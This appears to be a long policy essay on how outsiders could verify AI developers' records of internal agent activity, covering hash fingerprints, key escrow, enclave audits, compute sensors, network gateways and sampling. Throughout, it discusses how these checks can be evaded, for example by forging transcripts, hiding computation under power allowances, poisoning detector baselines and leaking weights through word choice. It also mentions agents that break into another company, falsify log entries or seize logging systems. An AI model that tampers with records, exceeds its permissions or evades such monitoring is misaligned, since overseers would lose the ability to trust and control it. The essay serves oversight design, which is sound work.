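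The developer has to send the fingerprints to someone outside the company. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tool for recording AI-assisted work, concedes that anyone who controls the storage could alter a record and then recompute all the hashes to match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud, which offers customers hashes of their activity logs. Those hashes are good evidence unless the dispute is with Amazon. For internal deployment, the dispute will usually be with the developer, or with an agent that has taken over the developer's servers, and neither can change a 32-byte fingerprint stored on someone else's computer.

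| What happens inside the developer | What an outsider with the fingerprints can tell |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a transcript from last month | It no longer fits the fingerprint |
| Someone deletes it | The developer can't produce a record that the tree contains |
| The developer refuses to hand it over | The same, without knowing whether it still exists |
| An agent writes a false entry | Nothing |
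| A run never reaches the log | Nothing |

Consecutive numbers make missing files easier to notice. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) uses them in a design for customers' records. In that design, a go-between can block a request but can't present a partial answer as complete. If OpenAI had kept one numbered tree for ExploitGym, METR would have known on its first day how many logged transcripts it had not received.

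But a run gets a number only if somebody logs it. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate because browsers reject unlogged ones, whereas an agent works just as well when nobody records it. Detecting unlogged runs requires evidence from outside the log, such as records of what the computers were doing.

The falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts would also have passed all these tests. A site owner can recognise a false certificate in the public log because the owner knows which ones are real, but nobody outside the developer has that knowledge about the transcripts.

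A fingerprint also protects only the records made before it is sent. An agent that took control of the logging system at 2:50 could rewrite everything recorded since 2:00, and the 3:00 fingerprint would match the altered version. Sending a fingerprint every minute would cut the unprotected period from an hour to a minute and still produce only about 17 megabytes a year. This shorter interval helps only if each step of a run enters the log as a separate record.

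### A copy that takes two people to open

Fingerprints reveal when a developer has destroyed a transcript, but recovering it requires a copy held by somebody else. The developer could encrypt each transcript with a separate key, send the encrypted files to an outside archive, and split each key among three holders so that any two of them can reconstruct it.

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each holder one point on the line y = 7 + 4x:

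- the first holder gets 11 (x = 1)
- the second gets 15 (x = 2)
- the third gets 19 (x = 3)

The first and third holders can work out that the slope is (19 − 11) ÷ 2 = 4, so the key is 11 − 4 = 7. The first holder alone learns nothing about the key, because 11 fits every possible key with some slope, such as a key of 2 with a slope of 9. Real systems use the same idea with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

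To see how much this helps, assume that each holder has a 5% chance of letting a thief get its share, and that these chances are independent. The thief needs at least two:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

The 5% is only an illustration. Holders can also lose their shares or refuse to use them, and if that has a 5% chance too, the same sum applies. Requiring all three holders would make theft even less likely but would often leave the files locked for good:

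| Who must take part | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that nobody can open the files |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Independence is hard to achieve. It fails if the holders store their shares with the same cloud company, if they use the same software to protect them, or if one government can compel all three. A 2% chance of a single event that exposes every share would raise the total risk from 0.7% to about 2.7%, removing most of the benefit. The holders should therefore be different kinds of organisation, in more than one country, with different suppliers. Two of them could also conspire to open files without permission, which is a reason for the archive to hold the encrypted files separately and release them only with a public notice.

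Splitting the key keeps the second copy from adding much to the risk of theft, but it does not protect the originals, which the developer still holds.

The key holders should make the same random checks as any other escrow agent, and they could also use the fingerprints to tell whether each transcript they open belongs to the tree. If one deposit in 20 were unreadable, a random sample of 50 would include at least one unreadable deposit about 92% of the time.

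A harder problem is that someone may break the encryption while the records still need to be secret. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades after AI companies privately told it about discoveries that put existing systems at risk. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to open later. The NSA did not say which algorithms were at risk, so its warning is not evidence that hash functions are among them. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards, but independent cryptographers judged the method far too slow to use.

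A developer can protect its fingerprints against such discoveries by hashing the archive again with a newer function and sending out the new root while the old one is still sound. But it can't protect encrypted files that someone has already stolen. The archive should therefore be able to change its encryption quickly and delete its copies when the retention period ends.

### Deleting personal data from a log that only grows

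A log that exposes every deletion seems to conflict with privacy laws, such as Europe's, that sometimes let employees or customers demand that a company erase their personal data. Certificate logs mostly avoid the problem because their contents are meant to be public.

The tree needs only the hash of a record, so the developer can erase the record and leave the hash. But if the record is short, someone may be able to recover it from the hash by guessing. A computer can hash every possible ten-digit phone number within minutes and find the one that matches. The developer should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and erase that number together with the record. The remaining hash can't then be used to guess the record, although lawyers might still argue about whether it counts as personal data.

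Erasing individual details would be better than erasing whole transcripts. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, replaces sensitive values in its log with hashes, so someone can reveal and verify a value later without the log storing it. A transcript could similarly keep each name or address as a separate record, so that erasing one customer's address would leave the agent's commands and reasoning in place.

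The encrypted copies need the same treatment. If each personal detail has its own key, two of the three holders can make the detail unreadable in the archive by destroying their shares of the key, without anyone having to find the file. The developer can't do this alone. Each erasure should also add an entry to the log with the date, the legal ground and the record's number. Anyone reading the log could then see if a developer had erased 4,000 records on privacy grounds in the week after an incident, and ask it to explain.

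### Asking a question without seeing the records

Most inspections don't require anyone to have a copy, or even to read many transcripts. Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, argued in *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that companies mainly fear what outsiders might learn by accident while looking for something legitimate. Under OpenMined's alternative, called structured transparency, a company and a researcher would agree on a question, and software would return only the answer. Trask compared this to a sniffer dog, which can find drugs in a bag without anyone going through the owner's other belongings.

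One way to do it is with a secure enclave, which *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the owner of the machine can't read it. It also signs a hash of all the running software, so people elsewhere can check, before sending their data, what will happen to it.

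Trask and colleagues designed their system for testing models, but a regulator could use something similar to ask how many of a developer's agents had used another person's credentials in March:

1. The regulator and the developer approve each other's code. Either can hide part of it, if software confirms that the hidden part uses only functions that can't send data out.
2. Both check the chip's signed hash against the code they approved.
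3. The developer sends in the March transcripts, and the regulator sends in its search instructions.
4. The enclave checks every transcript against the fingerprints that the regulator received in March, then runs the search.
5. It releases the agreed answer, such as "14 runs" and their record numbers, and shuts down.

The regulator never has the transcripts, and the developer doesn't learn exactly what the regulator was looking for. The transcripts are so long that the search would probably need a language model. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes an open-source model that runs inside an enclave and carries out only commands both sides have agreed on.

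Someone would still have to read the 14 runs to find out whether the agents had permission. The key holders could release those 14 and leave the rest encrypted.

#### The Google pilot

Google has tried part of this with a real product. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The testers couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and Google couldn't see the questions. Both the model and the questions were already public in an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation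 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues reported less than 5% extra computing. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. But the test used a small model on a single graphics chip. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that such methods needed to become much more efficient to be practical for frontier models. Searching hundreds of billions of tokens a day with a capable model would require a cluster of enclaves, which Trask and colleagues describe as future work.

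The pilot also required more trust in Google than the name "double-blind" suggests. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's proprietary code. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. Google was both the cloud company and the company under test, which weakens the usual argument that defeating an enclave would require the cloud company and the chip maker to conspire. Trask and colleagues are open about most of this, and AVERI accepted it. For an inspection of activity records, where the developer might have something to hide, the enclave should be in somebody else's data centre.

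#### How enclaves fail

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows what can go wrong with enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Meta had built a system that summarises people's WhatsApp messages in enclaves so that Meta itself can't read them. Before the launch, Trail of Bits, a security company, found 28 problems, eight of them severe.

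In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had hashed the software. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the signed hash would still have looked correct. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into one enclave reuse its signed report indefinitely to impersonate that enclave. Meta fixed the severe problems and left eight minor ones unresolved.

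Trail of Bits also warns that the chips don't fully resist someone with physical access and advanced equipment. For WhatsApp, that threat is mostly a rogue insider, but for activity records it could be the developer itself, if the enclave is in its building.

Enclaves therefore seem useful for routine questions, which would otherwise usually go unchecked. They are a weaker basis for clearing a developer that an inspector already suspects of lying, and in that case the inspector should read the transcripts.

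### The proposals of 2026

In February 2026, *Right to History* (2026) stated that nobody had yet applied transparency logs to AI agents' actions at the operating-system level. By the autumn, several designs used such logs to protect agents' records. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the record of a complete run with a signature and an outside timestamp, then adds it to a hash tree. It acknowledges that the underlying techniques are decades old.

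*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) would put the hashes on a blockchain, a shared database that no single operator controls. This removes the need to choose trustworthy recipients, but having three or four organisations compare hashes would work nearly as well and be easier to explain to a court. A bigger weakness is that the design protects "selected critical records", so if the developer makes the selection, it can leave out whatever it likes.

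*Agentic process evidence*, which Kainan and Hershman published in October, comes closest to giving developers a reason to log everything. When an agent's work ends in a change to a company's code, their software signs a statement that lists the hash of every session that contributed to the change. Before the code goes into use, a checkpoint blocks it if the statement is missing or a listed log doesn't match its hash, much as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. If a tool turns out to be compromised, the company can also use the statement to find every session that used it.

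But the company runs the checkpoint, stores the logs and holds the signing key, so an outsider has to trust the company at every step. Kainan and Hershman don't report having put the system into operation. It would also have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because agents that break into another company aren't trying to get code approved. The design would be much more useful to outsiders if the company regularly sent them a fingerprint of the whole log store.

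Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, is concerned with the tests that developers publish when they release a model. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that no outsider can confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, or that the transcript of the test is complete. Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash that identifies each version of a model it releases.
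2. It runs the safety tests in an enclave, which records the complete transcripts.
3. It places the model in escrow and commits in advance to a time for revealing it, such as when public models have already overtaken it on every risk that people track.

After the reveal, anyone could rerun the tests and compare the results with the recorded transcripts. The proposal doesn't cover internal use, but the third step would suit activity records well. Much of the sensitive information in a transcript becomes less sensitive over time, as developers fix the security flaws and competitors discover the training methods. A developer could agree to open its 2027 transcripts to accredited researchers in 2032, with personal details removed. Managers who knew this would have a reason to behave well even if no inspector came before then.

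It is unclear whether any frontier developer already sends fingerprints of its activity records to outsiders. The closest public examples use the same tools for other purposes. Google's pilot protected test questions, Meta publishes the identities of its approved WhatsApp machines in external logs, and NCC Group (2025) reviewed a Google system with a transparency log for its software. The US government has shown interest in enclaves. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing models while keeping the data confidential.

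Large developers clearly have the skills to run such a log, and the fingerprints would cost almost nothing. But they lack a reason as strong as the one browsers gave certificate authorities. A state that amended its law to close the gap LaRoche identified could give them one by requiring them to send out the fingerprints as well as keep the transcripts.

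## Compute monitoring: checking the records against what the machines did

Every test of a log can miss a run that nobody logged, but the run still uses chip time and electricity, and its chips exchange data with other machines. Proposals to oversee AI through its computing power, or compute, rely on these traces because someone other than the developer can hold the records of them. For example, a cloud company can record the chip time, and an inspector can own the electricity meter.

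Researchers designed most of these proposals for treaties, under which a state would want to know that its rival was not secretly training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. An inspector has to check that declared computing was what the developer says it was, and that there was no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. Activity records raise the same two problems on a smaller scale, because a stored transcript may be false and a run may have no transcript at all.

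### Shavit's scheme: fingerprints of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs without showing the inspector the model or its data. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained.) It works like this:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The chip keeps a hash of the copy.
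2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which is a different thing from an agent's transcript. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the weights from regular intervals.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of who owns each one, checks them for tampering, and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the training transcript that led to those weights. On a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, the inspector reruns a few short segments of the training and checks that each one ends roughly where the developer says it did.

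The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The inspector reruns only segments because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

A large run uses many chips, so the inspector can catch it by examining only a few. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 3,800 of them for 30 days, which is enough for a run of about 10^25 operations. Each chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average:

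chance that a given chip took part: 3,800 ÷ 100,000 = 3.8%

chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint: 1 − e^−3 = 95%

chance that a random inspection finds evidence: 3.8% × 95% = 3.6%

inspections needed for a 90% chance of success: log 0.1 ÷ log 0.964 = about 63

That is 63 inspections a month, or about 770 a year. Shavit calculates that 60 a year would be enough for a run just above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws. He estimates that around 230 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

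An inspector could use the scheme to learn how large a training run was, what data went into it, and what the resulting model can do. Shavit suggests that chips could also fingerprint finished models while they are in use. Regulators could then learn which internal models exist, which would help close one of the gaps that Kwon and Casper found in the law. But the fingerprints would not distinguish an agent that breaks into another company from one that fixes a bug, because both use the same weights.

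The biggest unsolved problem is forgery. A developer could invent a harmless training transcript that ends in the same weights, and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Researchers had found ways to cheat earlier versions of the segment test. One remedy is to make the developer commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't know which weights the chips will capture. This is hard to do when the model generates its own training data as it goes.

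*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a later system for fine-tuning that runs two separate checks. It first compares hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the stored data, then reruns small blocks of the computation in an enclave to confirm that the provider ran it honestly. Agents' transcripts also need this second kind of check.

### Recomputing what a model wrote

A model generates text one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is, and the software picks one using random numbers. An inspector who has the model, the text so far and the seed for those random numbers should be able to repeat the calculation and get the same token.

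In practice the results differ slightly because chips round numbers, and the total depends on the order in which they add them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens still matched when the provider and the inspector used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. This consistency was enough to catch a provider that had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. After 300 tokens, the test scored the substitute as more suspicious than an honest copy in over 99.9% of comparisons. Smaller changes were harder to detect, especially when the honest copies ran on different types of chip.

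*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the remaining differences usually aren't random either. A checker can reproduce them exactly from a record of the type of chip, the exact weights, how the developer split the model across chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one part of a small model, it predicted 71 million intermediate values without error.

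These methods could expose some edits that a hash would miss. Suppose that, before a transcript is hashed, someone deletes the step in which an agent logged in to another machine. The agent's next words depended on that step, so an inspector who reran the model from the shortened text should get different words. A small edit might be hard to tell from rounding noise with Karvonen and colleagues' method, but even one mismatch would need an explanation if the recomputation were exact.

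Recomputation would not catch everything:

- If someone cuts off the end of a transcript, there is no later text to give it away.
- If an agent read a false entry during the run, its response to that entry will reproduce perfectly.
- A developer could run the model again on a harmless version of the task and submit that transcript instead. Frequent fingerprints would limit the time it had to do this.

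The inspector also needs the original weights, so a developer would have to keep retired models in working order, including any it had locked away after an incident, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The checks could run on a trusted cluster so that the inspector never had a copy of the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof would in principle avoid this, because it shows that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

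Ordinary recomputation takes much less computing power. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day from a large model would take about three server processors, or at least thirty if they also have to imitate the chips' rounding.

### Cloud providers as record-keepers

An inspector can recompute a run only if there is a transcript of it. To find runs without one, the inspector needs records from someone other than the lab, and cloud companies already keep some. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies that rent out AI chips keep records for regulators, much as banks do.

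Cloud companies know who their customers are, which chips each one rented and for how many hours, because they have to bill them. They also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how busy each chip is. From these records they can estimate how much computing a customer did and whether it was mainly training a model or using one. Cloud services are normally designed so that the company can't see the customer's code or data.

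The proposal is mature because most of the records already exist. It is also fairly safe, because a thief who stole them would learn the size and timing of a developer's projects but none of the passwords or research in its transcripts. Customers also find it very difficult to falsify the hours on their bill. They can disguise the type of work, but this usually slows the work down.

Several research groups have measured how well outsiders can recognise the type of work a computer is doing. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but caution that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two more recent studies, which reached 97% and 98%. When an operator disguised its training in a way that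 was new to one of the classifiers, detection fell to 43%.

Billing data show how much computing a developer used, but very little about what its AI agents did with it. A bill for 10,000 chip hours is the same whether the agents used them for safety research or for attacking Hugging Face. A developer that rents a whole cluster usually decides which jobs run on it, so the cloud company may not have a list of them.

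The proposal is weakest where the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by calling its own computing internal. Extending the duty to such companies would produce records, but the developer would still hold them. Even a separate cloud company may be a close partner of the developer, as Microsoft has been of OpenAI, and may hesitate to report an important customer.

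### Sealed sensors at the data centre

Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem by bringing their own instruments. The IAEA puts cameras and radiation monitors inside nuclear plants. The state and the plant's operator host the equipment, but the agency seals it so that tampering leaves a mark. Inspectors later check the seals and confirm that the data came from the agency's device. The operator therefore can't secretly change what the equipment recorded.

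*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests something similar for data centres. Both sides would watch the entrances and exits, as under the START missile treaty, and inspectors would probably install their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of the entrances as feasible within two years. It would show whether someone had moved chips in or out, but not what the chips were doing.

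#### What the power supply reveals

A power meter gets closer to the computation, but it is weak evidence on its own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy Nvidia A100 chips use per operation. Even for numbers stored in the same format, the energy varied by a factor of two, mostly depending on the numbers themselves. Because an inspector has to allow for honest work that happens to use more energy, a dishonest lab can do its declared work with less and use the rest of the allowance for something else.

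In the worst case, an inspector could not use the readings to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. A real cheat might not reach this upper limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the limit fell to 0.059 times.

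That may be good enough for a treaty on giant training runs. It leaves a lot of room for agents. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5.9% of capacity is equivalent to 5,900 chips. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume for a large cluster, those chips could write a great deal:

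5,900 × 2,000 × 86,400 seconds = about 1 trillion tokens a day

This is nearly twice as much as METR has proposed being able to read.

A faster sensor can reveal the type of work as well as the amount. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it was answering requests. A detector built only from these recordings, with no examples of training, flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

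These results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a very small model, and the cheats were not adapted to the detector. The chip spent only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours answering requests, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. Even at the measured rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce around 27,000 alarms a day. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which needs to be explained but may have an innocent cause.

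The detector also depends on genuine reference recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training entirely, and nothing indicated that anything was wrong. Arms inspectors have a similar problem when they use a warhead as a template, because they first have to establish that it is real. Kimpson recommends that the inspector watch the reference recordings being made and regularly run hidden work to test the detector.

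For internal deployment, the more basic limitation is that running agents is permitted work. A model generating text for an attack should draw about the same current as one writing a bug report. The sensor could detect somebody secretly training a new model, but not an agent exceeding its permissions.

#### A gateway that records all the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would track the agents' activity much more closely. It would sit on the cables connecting a cluster to the outside and compute a hash of everything that passed through them. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the developer would store the content. Later, the inspector could pick a hash and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software would examine it without showing it to the inspector.

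Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The fibre carrying the hashes to the inspector passes through a splitter, a passive piece of glass that sends the developer a copy of the light, so the developer can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The inspector watches other parts of the device in the same way. To stop the developer from hiding messages in the traffic, the device overwrites unneeded fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and releases the data on a fixed schedule.

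A cheat could still hide information in the model's choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines this as a way to steal a model's weights, and tests recomputation as a defence on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. Based on its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. With 200,000 chips running at full speed, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation could prevent most of this leakage.

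The designers had customers' requests in mind. An internal agent may be in the same building as the machines it works on, so its commands might never cross the outer boundary. For these agents, the gateway would have to sit between the servers that run the model and everything else.

Suppose an agent works for nine hours and the developer's software never sends its transcript to storage. The records would show very different things:

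| Outside record | What it would show about the unlogged run | What it exposes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of weights on chips | Which model was on the chips, if an inspector sampled one of them | Hashes, plus whatever enters the trusted cluster | A design, with forgery unsolved |
| Cloud company's records | A few more chip hours | The size and timing of projects | Mostly in use already |
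| Power meter | Probably nothing | Total power use | Laboratory tests on A100 chips |
| Current sensor | Nothing, if running agents is permitted | The type of work on each chip | A test on one chip |
| Network gateway | Data that the developer can't match to a transcript | Hashes, plus any content the inspector requests | A design that nobody had built by June 2026 |

### Sampling 300 jobs

An outside record is most useful when an inspector compares it with the transcripts. The inspector takes a list of computing jobs, picks some at random, and asks the developer for the matching transcripts. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it traced messages back to the agents that wrote them.

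Suppose 1% of the transcripts are missing. Each random job then has a 99% chance of having its transcript, and the chance that all 300 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = about 95%

The inspector will therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time. The total number of jobs hardly matters, provided that it is much larger than the sample. A developer with ten million jobs needs no more checking than one with 100,000. What matters is how small a gap the inspector wants to find:

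| Share of transcripts missing | Random jobs needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Cankaya applies the same formula to false records and calculates that 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreported 0.1% of its records.

A company that ran ten million agents in a month could lose 1% of the transcripts, or 100,000, and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing a check of 300 random jobs. It could easily hide something the size of the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents. If only those 700 transcripts were missing, a sample of 300 from the full ten million would have only a 2% chance of including one. But if the inspector sampled 300 jobs from the hacking test alone, and that test had 50,000 runs, the chance would be over 98%. Inspectors should therefore take separate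 samples from the riskiest kinds of work, such as hacking tests and agents that can edit monitoring software.

The calculation's most demanding assumption is that the list of jobs is accurate and complete. If a developer deletes a job from the list along with its transcript, the inspector can never draw it for checking. With a list from the developer's own scheduling software, the inspector could still catch accidents and agents that could reach the transcripts but not the scheduler, but not a dishonest developer or an agent that controlled both systems. The network gateway would provide a better list because the inspector would already have the hashes.

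Chip hours could provide a rough check on the list. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, 1,000 chips could write about 173 billion tokens in a day. If the cloud company's records show that the chips were busy all day, but the listed runs add up to only 100 billion tokens, the developer would need to explain the difference. But speeds vary so much with the length of the text and the type of model that this check would reveal only large gaps.

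The inspector must also choose the jobs at random, after the developer has sent out fingerprints of its transcripts. Otherwise the developer could wait for the request and then write whatever was missing. Each job has to correspond to a particular transcript, but the same chips often work on many agents' requests at once. The list should therefore record each agent's session, with its start, end and number of tokens, so that the inspector can also notice a transcript that is too short.

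Finally, a missing transcript doesn't prove that anyone cheated. If crashes destroy 0.5% of a developer's transcripts, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing transcript 78% of the time, even if the developer is honest. The inspector would have to look into each gap, for instance by checking whether the machine crashed at that moment, and compare the overall rate of gaps with the rate the developer had reported in advance.

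### Cost, leaks, old chips and hidden sites

Sampling largely resolves the objection about cost, because an inspector can test 300 transcripts or recompute 3,200 sequences without reading the whole archive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Shavit's scheme could be much more expensive because chips have to pause, developers have to store many copies of the weights, and somebody has to build the trusted clusters. He notes that developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more easily than a 20% increase. The main expense of the current sensors may be investigating false alarms.

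The sensors could also reveal too much. Kimpson and colleagues point out that researchers have recovered a model's design from the magnetic signals its chip gives off. An inspector's probe could in principle do the same, so a developer has good reason to object if the probe sends raw readings off the premises. A sealed device could analyse the readings on site and send out only the alarms, though the developer would need a way to verify this. The gateway's splitters were designed to allow this kind of check, and billing records avoid most of the problem because they contain so little.

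Retrofitting is hardest for Shavit's scheme, which needs security features that many older chips lack. By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Baker and colleagues favour devices outside the chip partly because owners could add some of them to existing data centres, though the strongest kinds of network tap would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Recomputation needs better logging but no new equipment at the developer's site.

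None of the sensors can detect a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Shavit would track every advanced chip from the factory, which is plausible because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023. That would help inspectors find a site large enough to train a frontier model, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A hundred chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could generate 17 billion tokens a day, or more than 5,000 transcripts of three million tokens each. A developer could hide that many chips in an ordinary office building, or rent them abroad under another company's name.

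People may be more useful than sensors for detecting hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the most ready to use of their methods because they need no new technology, while the technical methods can probably be evaded until research has advanced considerably. How well whistleblowing and interviews work depends on how many people know about a site and how loyal those people are. A secret cluster would need technicians to install it and engineers to use it, but the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might not cover the technicians.
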